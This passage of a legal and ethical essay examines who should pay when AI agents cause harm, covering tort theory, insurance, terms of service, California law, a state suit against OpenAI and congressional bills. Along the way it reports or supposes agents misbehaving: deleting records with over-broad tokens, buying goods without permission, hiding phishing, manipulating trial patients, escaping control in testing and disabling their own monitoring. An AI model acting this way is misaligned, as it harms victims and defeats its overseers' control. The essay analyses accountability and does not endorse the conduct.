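The engineer who connects an agent to other systems usually decides what access it gets, and she tends to have more control over that than over anything else in the project. She may be unable to stop the launch, change the vendor's defaults or get two more days, but she can often still choose a narrower access token or schedule a separate backup without asking anyone. She deserves little blame for what she tried and failed to change, and the fact that she eventually gave in doesn't reduce the blame due to the manager who overruled her. It's much harder to excuse her for using a broad token when she could have chosen a narrower one.

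## Who ought to bear the cost of harm

An engineer who gives her agent a broad access token when she could have chosen a narrower one is careless even if the agent never uses it, but nobody can make her pay for damage that didn't happen. She can therefore deserve blame without owing compensation. The difference is clearest when two people make the same mistake and, through bad luck, only one of them causes harm.

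### Two careless engineers

Suppose Ruth and Daniel work for different companies that run booking systems for clinics. Each leaves a token for their company's whole cloud account in a file that an agent can read. Ruth's agent never opens the file, but Daniel's opens it and uses the token to delete the appointment records, which costs the clinics $400,000.

Philosophers call this problem moral luck, a term that Bernard Williams introduced in 1976. Thomas Nagel, replying to him, compared a drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement with one who swerves and kills somebody. Most people blame the second driver far more, yet they also tend to accept an argument like this one:

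1. People deserve blame only for what they control.
2. Ruth and Daniel controlled the same things and made the same choices.
3. So they deserve the same blame.

Nagel thought the first premise created a problem. Luck also determines whether an engineer's job involves agents and how careful a temperament she was born with. If we subtract everything a person doesn't control, there may be nothing left to blame. This is a serious puzzle about blame in general, but it gives no reason to blame Daniel more than Ruth.

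A bad result is often evidence that somebody was especially careless, but we know that Daniel wasn't. People also judge decisions by their results when they shouldn't. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same decision as worse after hearing that it had turned out badly. So Ruth and Daniel seem to deserve the same blame. A manager who ignores mistakes like Ruth's will learn about careless settings only from disasters. Daniel must also explain the loss of the records and help rebuild them.

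Arguably, they should also pay the same. If one such token in 100 led to a loss of this size, charging $4,000 for each token and putting the money in a shared fund would cover all the losses, and nobody would face ruin for a common lapse. But nobody knows about Ruth's token, and the clinics need their money now. Courts therefore wait for harm and base the payment on the size of the loss. Liability insurance is closer to the shared fund, because companies pay premiums whether or not their lapses lead to harm.

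Since payment depends on the loss, the person most to blame isn't automatically the right one to pay. The clinics can lose $400,000 without anyone being to blame.

### The possible payers

The company that put the agent to work is the obvious candidate:

1. People who expose others to a risk for their own gain should pay if the harm happens.
2. The deployer decides what its agent can reach, and benefits from the agent's work.
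3. So the deployer should pay.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that a company should be liable for errors in the summaries its AI writes. A company that hired people to write them would be liable for the same errors, he says, so excusing one that uses AI would reward it for replacing people.

The newsletter secureagentics objects that model providers sell systems with a known weakness to prompt injection, then use their terms of service to make the customer bear the consequences. That complaint is fair, but it concerns who should bear the loss in the end. A patient whose medicine went to the wrong house can find the pharmacy but may not know which model it uses. The pharmacy can pay her first and then claim the money from its suppliers.

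A different argument supports charging the model developer:

1. A loss should fall on whoever knows most about the danger and can do most to reduce it.
2. Model developers know most about how their models fail, and one improvement in training protects every company that uses the model.
3. So the model developer should pay.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) makes the second premise more specific. Developers can redesign the system, pay for more alignment research or test a model longer before releasing it, and they know better than regulators which of these would help. But a developer doesn't know which database table holds the only copy of a clinic's records. If it had to pay for every loss, its customers would have little reason to limit what their agents could reach, and careful customers would subsidise careless ones through higher prices. This is a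 good reason not to charge the developer for every loss, but a weak one when an agent gets past limits that the customer had set and tested.

Tool vendors and infrastructure providers choose default settings that many of their customers never look at. If someone who makes a choice on other people's behalf should pay when it goes wrong, then a provider should pay for the damage done by a dangerous default. Providers can object that they can't guarantee data worth millions when they charge a few dollars a month to store it, and that experienced customers want fast deletion and access tokens with broad permissions. Making the safe setting the default and letting customers turn it off would largely meet these objections. A customer who knowingly turns it off should bear the risk, because the choice was then theirs.

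A user who understands a risk, could have avoided it and wants the benefit seems to have little to complain about if he loses his own data. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows how much this depends on what customers know. If they know how dangerous each seller's product is, they will avoid the most dangerous ones, so sellers will have a reason to be careful even without liability. If they know only the average danger, a seller who spends money on safety can't charge more for it, so sellers take too little care. In that case, Shavell concludes, courts shouldn't accept the defence that the customer assumed the risk.

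Until recently, most buyers of agents knew at most how dangerous agents were on average. Gray Swan's tracker now lets them compare how often different models cheat, but no similar comparison seems to exist for how hosting companies handle deletions.

A user may also have accepted a smaller risk than the one that materialised. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs. The reporter had logged it in to his grocery account, but OpenAI's safeguards were supposed to stop it from buying anything without permission. He had arguably accepted the risk that Operator would choose eggs poorly, but he had not accepted the risk that it would buy them without asking.

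### Charging whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply

Each of these arguments fits some accidents better than others. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to choose among them in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed charging the party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply, which economists call the cheapest cost avoider.

*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned the idea into a test for courts. Under the Hand test, a judge must decide whether a precaution was worth its cost. Under the test the paper proposes, the judge only has to decide which party was best placed to make that decision and act on it. That party pays, whether or not it was careless.

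Under the test, who should pay depends on the failure. Suppose an agent that only needs to read a table holds a token that also allows deletion, and it deletes the table. The deployer should pay, because one of its engineers could have created a narrower token in ten minutes. The provider doesn't know what the agent is for, and the model developer could have prevented the deletion only by training a model that never misuses a permission.

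Suppose a provider makes every deletion final at once. Suppose also that 10,000 customers would each have to spend $200 to protect themselves, or $2 million in total, while the provider could add a two-day delay for $50,000. Here the provider should pay, even though each customer could have bought protection.

The model developer is the best party to bear the cost when a deployer has set clear limits, checked that they work and given the agent only the access it needs, but the agent gets past the limits anyway. The deployer's only remaining precaution may be to stop using agents, while the developer can retrain the model. A written instruction doesn't count as such a limit, because nothing enforces it.

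In some accidents, more than one party could easily have prevented or limited the harm. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data with another company, and Railway could have delayed deletions made through its API, as it did for those made on its website. It makes sense to divide the loss in such cases, because if only one party pays, the other has less reason to take precautions.

Calabresi's principle is unfair when the victim is the cheapest avoider. A patient could print her appointments every week for a few cents, which might prevent any harm to her if a clinic's agent deleted the records. But she should not have to guard against a risk that other people run for their own profit. The principle works much better for dividing a loss among companies that chose to build, sell or use the agent.

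Courts also need reliable evidence of what each party could have done to prevent the harm. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) points out that developers can design the records on which their future liability depends. A vendor of coding agents could do the same. If its software records every approval a user clicks but not the warnings it failed to show, courts will take the user for the cheapest avoider more often than they should.

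### Negligence compared with strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) compares the two rules with an example in which an accident causes a loss of 100, which could be in thousands of dollars.

| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
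|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected loss | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Cost of care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total cost | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society because it has the lowest total cost. Without any liability, a company interested only in its own money would take no care. Under strict liability, it has to pay the total cost, so it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, if courts require moderate care, the company spends 3 on precautions and owes nothing further, which is much cheaper than an expected liability of 15. Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care, as long as courts set the standard correctly and can tell whether the company met it.

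Negligence and strict liability lead to different amounts of risky activity. Suppose a property firm uses an agent to update records, and each run causes outsiders $20 of expected harm even with reasonable care. The first run of the day is worth $100 to the firm, the second $50 and the third $10. Under negligence, the careful firm owes nothing and makes all three runs. Under strict liability, it makes only two, because the third would bring in $10 but cost it an expected $20 in damages.

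Making the person behind an AI agent pay for harm that was impracticable to prevent can still lead them to use the agent less, or not at all for work worth only $10. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents their own limited-liability companies, overlooks this effect when it concludes that making the person pay in such cases deters nothing.

Strict liability also spares courts from judging choices they understand poorly, such as which model an engineer should have used. *Acting with AI* acknowledges that it suits cases where nobody can reconstruct how the person and the AI shared the work. American product liability was once meant to offer the same advantage, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how it has moved back towards negligence. Someone who claims that a design was defective usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which is hard when the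 product is a neural network.

Strict liability has drawbacks too. Shavell proves that when victims can also reduce the harm, no rule based on the parties' care and the amount of harm gives both sides ideal incentives. The injurer and the victim would each have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of activity, which is impossible. Strict liability therefore makes most sense where victims can do little to reduce the harm, as with patients who have never heard of the agent.

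In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, the law professor Mark Geistfeld (2026) raises another objection to strict liability. Many people already have insurance against injury. If strict liability makes companies insure against the same losses, people may pay twice for the same protection, and that could cost them more than they gain in safety. The objection is strong when the victims are the company's customers, who pay for its insurance through higher prices. It is weaker for strangers, who don't pay those prices, and for losses that people seldom insure, such as an unusable booking.

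American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Using agents is now so common that it would probably fail the second condition. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should drop that condition. He seems right, since an activity doesn't become safer for strangers when many companies take it up.

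### Weil's proposal for AI developers

Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for the companies that develop the most advanced models. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares their work to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must pay for the injuries they cause however careful they were.

Weil's main reason is that courts examine too little in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat developers the same way. They would ask whether a company had run the standard tests, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody knew how to make safe.

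Weil gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities, and hides this so well that a user taking reasonable care wouldn't discover it. The victims may be unable to name any precaution that the developer should have taken. Weil would make the developer pay if a person who did the same things would be liable and neither the user nor any company that modified the model could have foreseen the agent's conduct.

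Strict liability can't deter harms whose damages are too large for anyone to pay. Weil therefore adds punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, for accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In one of his examples, an agent recruits patients for a drug trial by manipulating them, and some suffer terrible side effects and sue. A court can order compensation for those injuries, but the agent's deception suggests that a more capable version could do far worse.

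The size of the payment depends on how many such near misses occur for each catastrophe. If there are N near misses per catastrophe and a catastrophe would cost H, each near miss should carry a charge of about

H / N

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and companies can insure against judgments of up to $10 billion. If there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, dividing the cost among them would make each charge $1 billion, which a court could enforce. If there were only ten, each charge would be $100 billion, too much for a court to enforce.

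A more basic problem with the formula is that nobody knows N or H. Companies might also train their models to avoid small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the large danger in place. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that courts should charge most for small harms closely tied to the large risk. That would help, but juries would have to judge something AI researchers disagree about. An ordinary database deletion would presumably bring little in punitive damages, since it is little evidence of whether a model could cause a disaster.

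Critics worry that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that if a model's benefits are much larger than its risks, the developer and its customers will be willing to pay for the harm. Liability would deter a release only when the model's expected harm came close to its benefits, and then society should want the company to hesitate. This reply is good but incomplete, because the developer and its customers don't receive all the benefits. Suppose a model does $100 million of good, of which they receive $30 million, and causes $40 million of harm. Society gains from the model, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would not release it. Subsidies could make up the difference for the most valuable uses.

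Small firms may find insurance and lawsuits harder to afford. Weil's rule targets the largest developers, and an insurer can charge a small company less if its agent can do less damage. But a company with five employees can also put a very capable agent in charge of a large hospital's records, and the company's size does not reduce the risk to patients. Exempting small firms without considering what their agents can access would be a mistake.

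It is harder to decide who should be liable for harm by open models, whose weights anyone can download. The original developer may earn nothing from a user on another continent, can't switch off that user's copy and may not know that somebody has removed its safeguards. Holding the developer strictly liable for everything people do with such a model could end open releases. Weil thinks the developer might still be liable for harm by a modified version, but his test for the phishing agent would first hold liable a company that changed the model, if it could have foreseen the harm. That seems the right order for open models, because the company that modifies a model and gives it access to a live system can test what it has made, and the original developer can't.

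Other scholars, including Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, want courts to play a smaller part and see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulators can take over. Weil (2024) responds to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. These scholars have a point about the largest risks, since even Weil would consider requiring official approval for models if near misses turned out to be rare.

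### When the responsible party can't pay

A company with $50,000 in the bank can run an agent capable of destroying data worth $5 million. Once the damage exceeds what the company can pay, its owners lose nothing more if the damage grows. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and Shavell showed in 1986 how this problem weakens both strict liability and negligence rules.

His table of care levels can illustrate this. A company with only 50 to lose would expect to pay 7.5 under strict liability if it took no care. Moderate care would cost 3 and leave an expected payment of 5, for a total of 8, so the company takes no care. With these numbers, strict liability produces moderate care only if the company has more than 60. A negligence rule does so if the company has more than 20, because a company that takes moderate care owes no damages. So strict liability, though better at limiting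 activity, can be worse at making poor companies careful.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil argues for compulsory insurance, so that AI developers would have to show that they can pay for harm, as drivers and nuclear operators do. Insurers would then have their own money at stake and a reason to inspect the developer's precautions. In 1894, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. An AI insurer could likewise refuse to cover a company that keeps production tokens where its agents can read them. But Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that insurance only has this effect if companies are liable, because a company that never has to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it.

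Another answer is joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect everything he is owed from any one of the parties at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, give the example of a $100,000 loss in which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich company 1% and a penniless one 98%. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich company. If each defendant paid only its own share, he would get $1,000.

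Making the company with 1% of the fault pay the missing $98,000 looks harsh, but otherwise the victim would bear that loss.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how people divide fault when an AI does damage. They gave each of 199 Americans two of four stories. In one story, a restaurant owner gives an AI the password to a server he shares with an electronics shop and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI finds the server full and deletes old orders, most of which belong to the shop. The shop's owner had set up the server and ignored two emails recommending free backups.

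In about 37% of the usable answers to this story, participants gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and had participants divide the fault again. Across all four stories, participants had blamed the AI in 97 answers. In 71 of these (73%), they moved part of that blame to the user or the victim instead of giving it all to the company behind the AI. In most of the 71, they may have just scaled up everyone else's share, but in 26 they gave the user or victim more than that would explain.

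The result suggests that blaming an AI can cost the victim money. It doesn't prove that the jurors treated the shop owner unfairly, because they read short stories online, without lawyers or discussion among themselves, and the researchers had written him to be roughly half at fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, whose compensation would shrink with or without this rule.

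Haykel discusses a third possibility, a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. It could pay a patient within weeks. But if every company contributed the same amount, careful companies would pay for harm caused by careless ones, so contributions would have to depend on what a company lets its agents do.

### What insurers covered and excluded in 2026

Few companies could rely on a fund in 2026, and their ordinary insurance was becoming less dependable. In January, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Under one exclusion, a company's general liability policy does not cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition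 of generative AI includes systems that create text or code, so the exclusion would seem to apply to most agents.

*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that by July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management (2026) that she expected rapid adoption but that nobody yet knew how broad the exclusions would be. According to Insurance News, the broker Gallagher says the exclusions have begun to appear in policies.

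Other insurance policies may still pay. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks cyber or property insurance may cover business interruptions that involve AI, and Fenwick, another law firm, notes that policies for technology companies could cover liability for software errors. Some insurers also sell policies specifically for AI. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that underwriters at Lloyd's now back policies against chatbot errors.

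A company whose agent deletes its own database may be more likely to receive an insurance payout than one whose agent injures a stranger. Insurance should be more likely to cover the stranger's injury, because only the company chose to take the risk. A pharmacy should check whether its general policy excludes harm caused by AI agents before it connects one to prescriptions.

### Outsiders and the deployer's own losses

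If an agent destroys only its deployer's data, the deployer should usually bear the loss, because it chose the access, expected to benefit and could have kept a backup. It should recover from a supplier only if the supplier misled it or could most easily have prevented the loss, for example if the supplier's website promised two days to cancel a deletion but the deletion was immediately final.

Outsiders have a stronger claim. They got nothing from the agent, couldn't compare vendors and had no say over its permissions. Weil adds that they can't punish a dangerous company by taking their business elsewhere. It seems fair for the deployer to compensate them first, even if it was careful, and then recover what it can from its suppliers. The rental firms that used PocketOS fall in between, since they chose their supplier and could negotiate with it.

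Someone might object that this treats agents more harshly than people. If a clerk makes a mistake that no careful clerk could have avoided, the patient usually gets no compensation. A company might then keep the clerk even if an agent would make fewer mistakes.

The rule can avoid this by holding an agent to the same standard as a person. If a court would find a clerk careless for sending medicine to the wrong address and make his employer pay, it should also make the employer pay when an agent does the same thing. The patient then doesn't have to prove that an engineer chose the wrong model or permission. Weil uses a similar comparison for developers, and it suits deployers at least as well, because they have put the agent in the clerk's place.

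### Whether an engineer should pay personally

An engineer should not have to pay out of her own savings for damage caused by ordinary carelessness. The best reasons to make her pay are that she would read a token's permissions more carefully and that she may have had more control over the access than anyone else in the company, but these reasons don't justify it.

Her employer takes the profit from the agent, sets her deadlines and can insure against the loss. She earns a salary that doesn't grow with the value of the data, and very few engineers could pay $400,000. The threat of financial ruin would probably make some engineers hide their mistakes when the company most needs to hear about them. It would also drive careful people away from the work that most requires care.

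An engineer should pay if she caused the harm on purpose or lied to conceal a danger. A founder or freelancer who deploys an agent is also in a different position from an employee, since she takes the profit and can buy insurance. If an employee was merely careless, the company has better remedies than making her pay, such as training her, having a colleague check her work or taking away her right to create tokens. It can use these on both Ruth and Daniel, whereas only Daniel would be asked to pay.

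## How contracts and law assign the cost today

Suppose the clinics demand $400,000 from Daniel's company for their deleted records, and the company wants its suppliers to pay part of it. Its lawyers will start with the terms of service the company accepted when it opened each account.

### What the terms of service say

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 such documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers read them independently, sorted the clauses by subject and discussed unclear cases until they agreed. They last checked the documents in February 2026.

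Providers consistently give users both the rights to the tool's output and the responsibility for it. GitHub makes users fully responsible for the suggestions they accept from its Copilot assistant. Anthropic's consumer terms also cover "Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems, and put these solely at the user's risk. That clause seems to cover an agent that deletes a database.

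The documents differ more on who pays. Several contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover somebody else's losses:

- Replit's users must cover any loss that Replit suffers because of their use of the platform.
- Cursor's users must defend its maker, Anysphere, against claims that arise from unauthorised use, violations of law or content they submitted.
- JetBrains' users must do the same for claims about their inputs and outputs.
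- OpenAI indemnifies some business customers, but not those who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features.
- Anthropic caps its total liability to a consumer at the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater.

OpenAI's promise mainly covers claims that the model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property, so it wouldn't cover a lost database. Under a cap like Anthropic's, a customer who had paid $600 and lost data worth $400,000 could recover at most $600, or 0.15% of the loss.

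Treude did not try to cover every contract. The Anthropic terms in the sample are for consumers, and a company that buys through a business agreement gets different ones. A bank can negotiate a higher cap, while a firm with five employees usually has to accept the standard terms.

Treude objects that these documents treat delegating work to an agent like using a tool. The terms assume that the user can check everything, which was reasonable when an assistant suggested a line of code and a programmer read it before accepting it, but is less reasonable when an agent runs 200 commands in an afternoon. The objection is weaker for a token's permissions, which the customer needs to check only once.

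Courts don't enforce every contract term that limits liability. In California, a contract can't excuse a company from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, and courts there generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence. But if the harm came from ordinary carelessness, courts will usually hold a business to a low cap it accepted.

### People who never signed

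A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a pharmacy's agent sends a patient the wrong tablets, the liability cap in the pharmacy's contract with its vendor doesn't limit what the patient can claim from that vendor. The contract doesn't give the patient a right to sue either, so she has to base any claim on negligence or product liability law.

An indemnity in a contract can still shift the final cost from one company to another, without reducing what the patient receives. Suppose the patient wins $300,000 from the vendor, and the pharmacy had promised to indemnify the vendor. The vendor must pay her and can then demand the money from the pharmacy. If the pharmacy has only $50,000, the vendor bears the other $250,000.

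### Employers and their engineers

The pharmacy is the most obvious party for the patient to sue. Under the American doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Setting up an agent's credentials is ordinary work for an engineer, so if she did it carelessly, her employer must pay for the harm.

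An agent isn't an employee in this sense, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person who can commit a wrong. If a clerk carelessly misreads an address, the pharmacy pays, however careful its managers were, but if an agent makes the same mistake, the patient has to show that the company or somebody working for it was careless, for example in choosing the agent's permissions. Holding an agent to a clerk's standard would remove that difficulty, but in most places it would probably require a change in the law.

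The engineer is also personally liable for her own negligence, because her employer's liability doesn't replace hers. People seldom sue her, mostly for practical reasons. The company has more money and probably insurance, and an outsider may not know who created the token. Suing her too would add legal work without adding much to what the patient could collect.

If somebody sues an engineer, her employer often has to cover the cost. California's Labor Code requires employers to indemnify employees for losses they necessarily incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs. This includes losses from obeying an unlawful order, unless the employee believed at the time that the order was unlawful. An engineer who obeys an order she knows breaks medical privacy rules could therefore lose her indemnity.

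Elsewhere an employer may in theory be able to recover its loss from a careless employee. The best-known example is the English case *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), in which a lorry driver backed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then sued the driver in the company's name, and the House of Lords held that the driver had to repay the money. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

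A freelance engineer has much less protection than an employee. A client usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's negligence, so an injured person has more reason to sue the engineer directly. The contract may also require her to indemnify the client, so she has good reason to read that clause before connecting an agent to someone else's live system.

### When the loss is only money

Many people harmed by an agent lose only money. For example, a car rental firm may lose a day's business because its booking system is down, even though nobody is hurt and none of its cars is damaged. American courts often reject negligence claims for such losses under the economic loss rule.

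In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied the rule to a gas leak that had driven thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. The court held that nearby shops that had lost customers couldn't sue the gas company in negligence for their lost income, because the leak had neither injured them nor damaged their property.

The usual defence of the rule is that one mistake can affect an almost unlimited number of people. If a cloud provider's error closes 10,000 shops for a day and each loses $1,000, the total is $10 million, not counting losses to the shops' suppliers. A second defence is that businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance, which is a fairly good argument when a company chose its hosting provider but a poor one when the injured party is an outsider.

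The rule has exceptions. Someone can sometimes recover a purely financial loss if they relied on a careless false statement or had a special relationship with the defendant. The rule also doesn't prevent claims under a contract. It doesn't apply to the patient who took the wrong tablets, because she suffered a physical injury.

The rule may not apply to deleted data if a court regards the data as damaged property. American courts have disagreed about whether it is, mostly in disputes over whether property damage insurance covers lost data. Someone who has lost only files therefore can't be sure how a court will rule.

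### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI agent acted on its own. The section applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the person suing. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), "the defendant may not assert, that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

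The section came from bill AB 316. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, reports that committee staff knew of no defendant who had won with this argument. Air Canada had tried a similar argument. Its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

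The bill's co-sponsor compared the defence to a negligent dog owner blaming the dog (Children's Advocacy Institute, *Request for Signature*, 2025). The comparison is apt because it still leaves open whether the owner was negligent.

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version. They feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI had behaved, even if the evidence was relevant to causation or to somebody else's fault. The final text deals with this by expressly leaving three kinds of argument open:

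- The defendant can dispute causation, for instance by showing that the data was already corrupt before the agent touched it.
- The defendant can argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable.
- The defendant can present evidence that another person or entity was also at fault, such as a vendor whose sandbox failed.

The bill passed unanimously after these amendments, according to the Children’s Advocacy Institute.

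The change is therefore modest. A claimant must still prove everything she had to before, including carelessness if she is suing for negligence. A company can no longer argue that the agent, not the company, did it, but it can argue that it took proper care and couldn't have foreseen what happened. That argument may rely on the same facts, so lawyers will probably rework some of the old defence as a claim about foreseeability.

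The California provision is most useful when several parties are in court. Nguyen and colleagues found that some people partly blame an AI, but a defendant in California that wants to reduce its own share of the fault now has to blame another person or company.

### Why the hacking law fits agents badly

An agent that uses a stolen password to enter another company's computers does something a person could go to prison for. Under the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, most hacking offences require a person to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

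Prosecutors had little trouble meeting this requirement in the case of Robert Morris, who released a worm in 1988. The worm did far more damage than he expected, but he had designed it to enter other people's computers. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access and didn't have to prove that he intended the damage.

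Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a login page, and the agent finds a supplier's password and uses it to enter the supplier's server. The engineer didn't intend that access, so prosecutors can't easily attribute the necessary intent to her, and the law doesn't recognise the agent as someone who can have it. They would have a much stronger case if she had told the agent to get in by any means, or had watched it break in and let it continue.

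The same statute lets some victims sue for compensation, but they face the same problem with intent. It also expressly bars civil claims for negligent software design, which is roughly what a victim would want to allege against an agent's developer.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, relays a Bloomberg report in which legal experts raised the problem of intent. One of them, Gabriel Weil, said that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." He was warning about what could happen, but in many cases someone will still be liable in negligence, at least if the victim suffered more than financial loss.

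The warning is awkward for the Trump administration, which prefers lawsuits to new rules. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. But the threat of lawsuits deters only companies that could lose in court, and the White House's instruction gives victims no right to payment.

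### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, using general laws that don't mention AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit, filed in San Francisco, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The suit alleges unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim seems to require proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack, so the state avoids the main difficulty with the hacking statute.

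*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored warning signs and didn't monitor its experiments properly. It allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public.

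If many of those incidents happened before July, they are strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack of this kind. The dates matter more than the total, because later incidents can't show what the company should have expected in July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions other evidence in the complaint that came too late to show this, OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could disable their own monitoring. The report does support the state's argument that the danger continues, which is relevant to whether a court should order changes.

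Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the suit singles the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. His first point could help the state, because it is hard to call a problem surprising if every major lab has identified it.

The state is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, make the defendants give up any resulting profits, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of about 53 undisclosed incidents, the penalties would total about $265,000 for the two defendants, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But courts sometimes count a misleading statement once for every person it reached, which could make the total very large.

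Little of the money would go to anyone the agents harmed. Xinhua mentions that the agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face. The state seeks restitution only of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, so Hugging Face and its customers would have to bring their own claims for any other losses. The suit was less than three weeks old in early December, so all of this remains to be proved.

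### Bills in Congress

Congress was considering several ways to make such claims easier, though none was law by early December 2026.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the hacking statute and create civil and criminal liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes the main provisions. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could bring cases.

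The proposed standard is stricter for developers than for operators, because a developer could be liable for something it didn't know but should have. Much would therefore depend on who counts as a developer. A company that writes software around somebody else's model might count as an agent's developer even if it trained no model. Its engineers would then have to think about hacking even if they only wanted the agent to answer customers' emails.

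At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, the law professor Paul Ohm made broader suggestions. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm raised the possibility of letting consumers sue both developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack, and recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths linked to such attacks. Under these proposals, a pharmacy could be liable along with the company that trained its model.

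The bill's prospects are uncertain. Graham writes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse mentions only plans to introduce it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position conflicts with that of much of his party and the White House. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

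Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act the following week. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be strictly liable. As described, the draft targets developers, so a patient harmed because an engineer chose too broad a token would still need to prove that the pharmacy was negligent.

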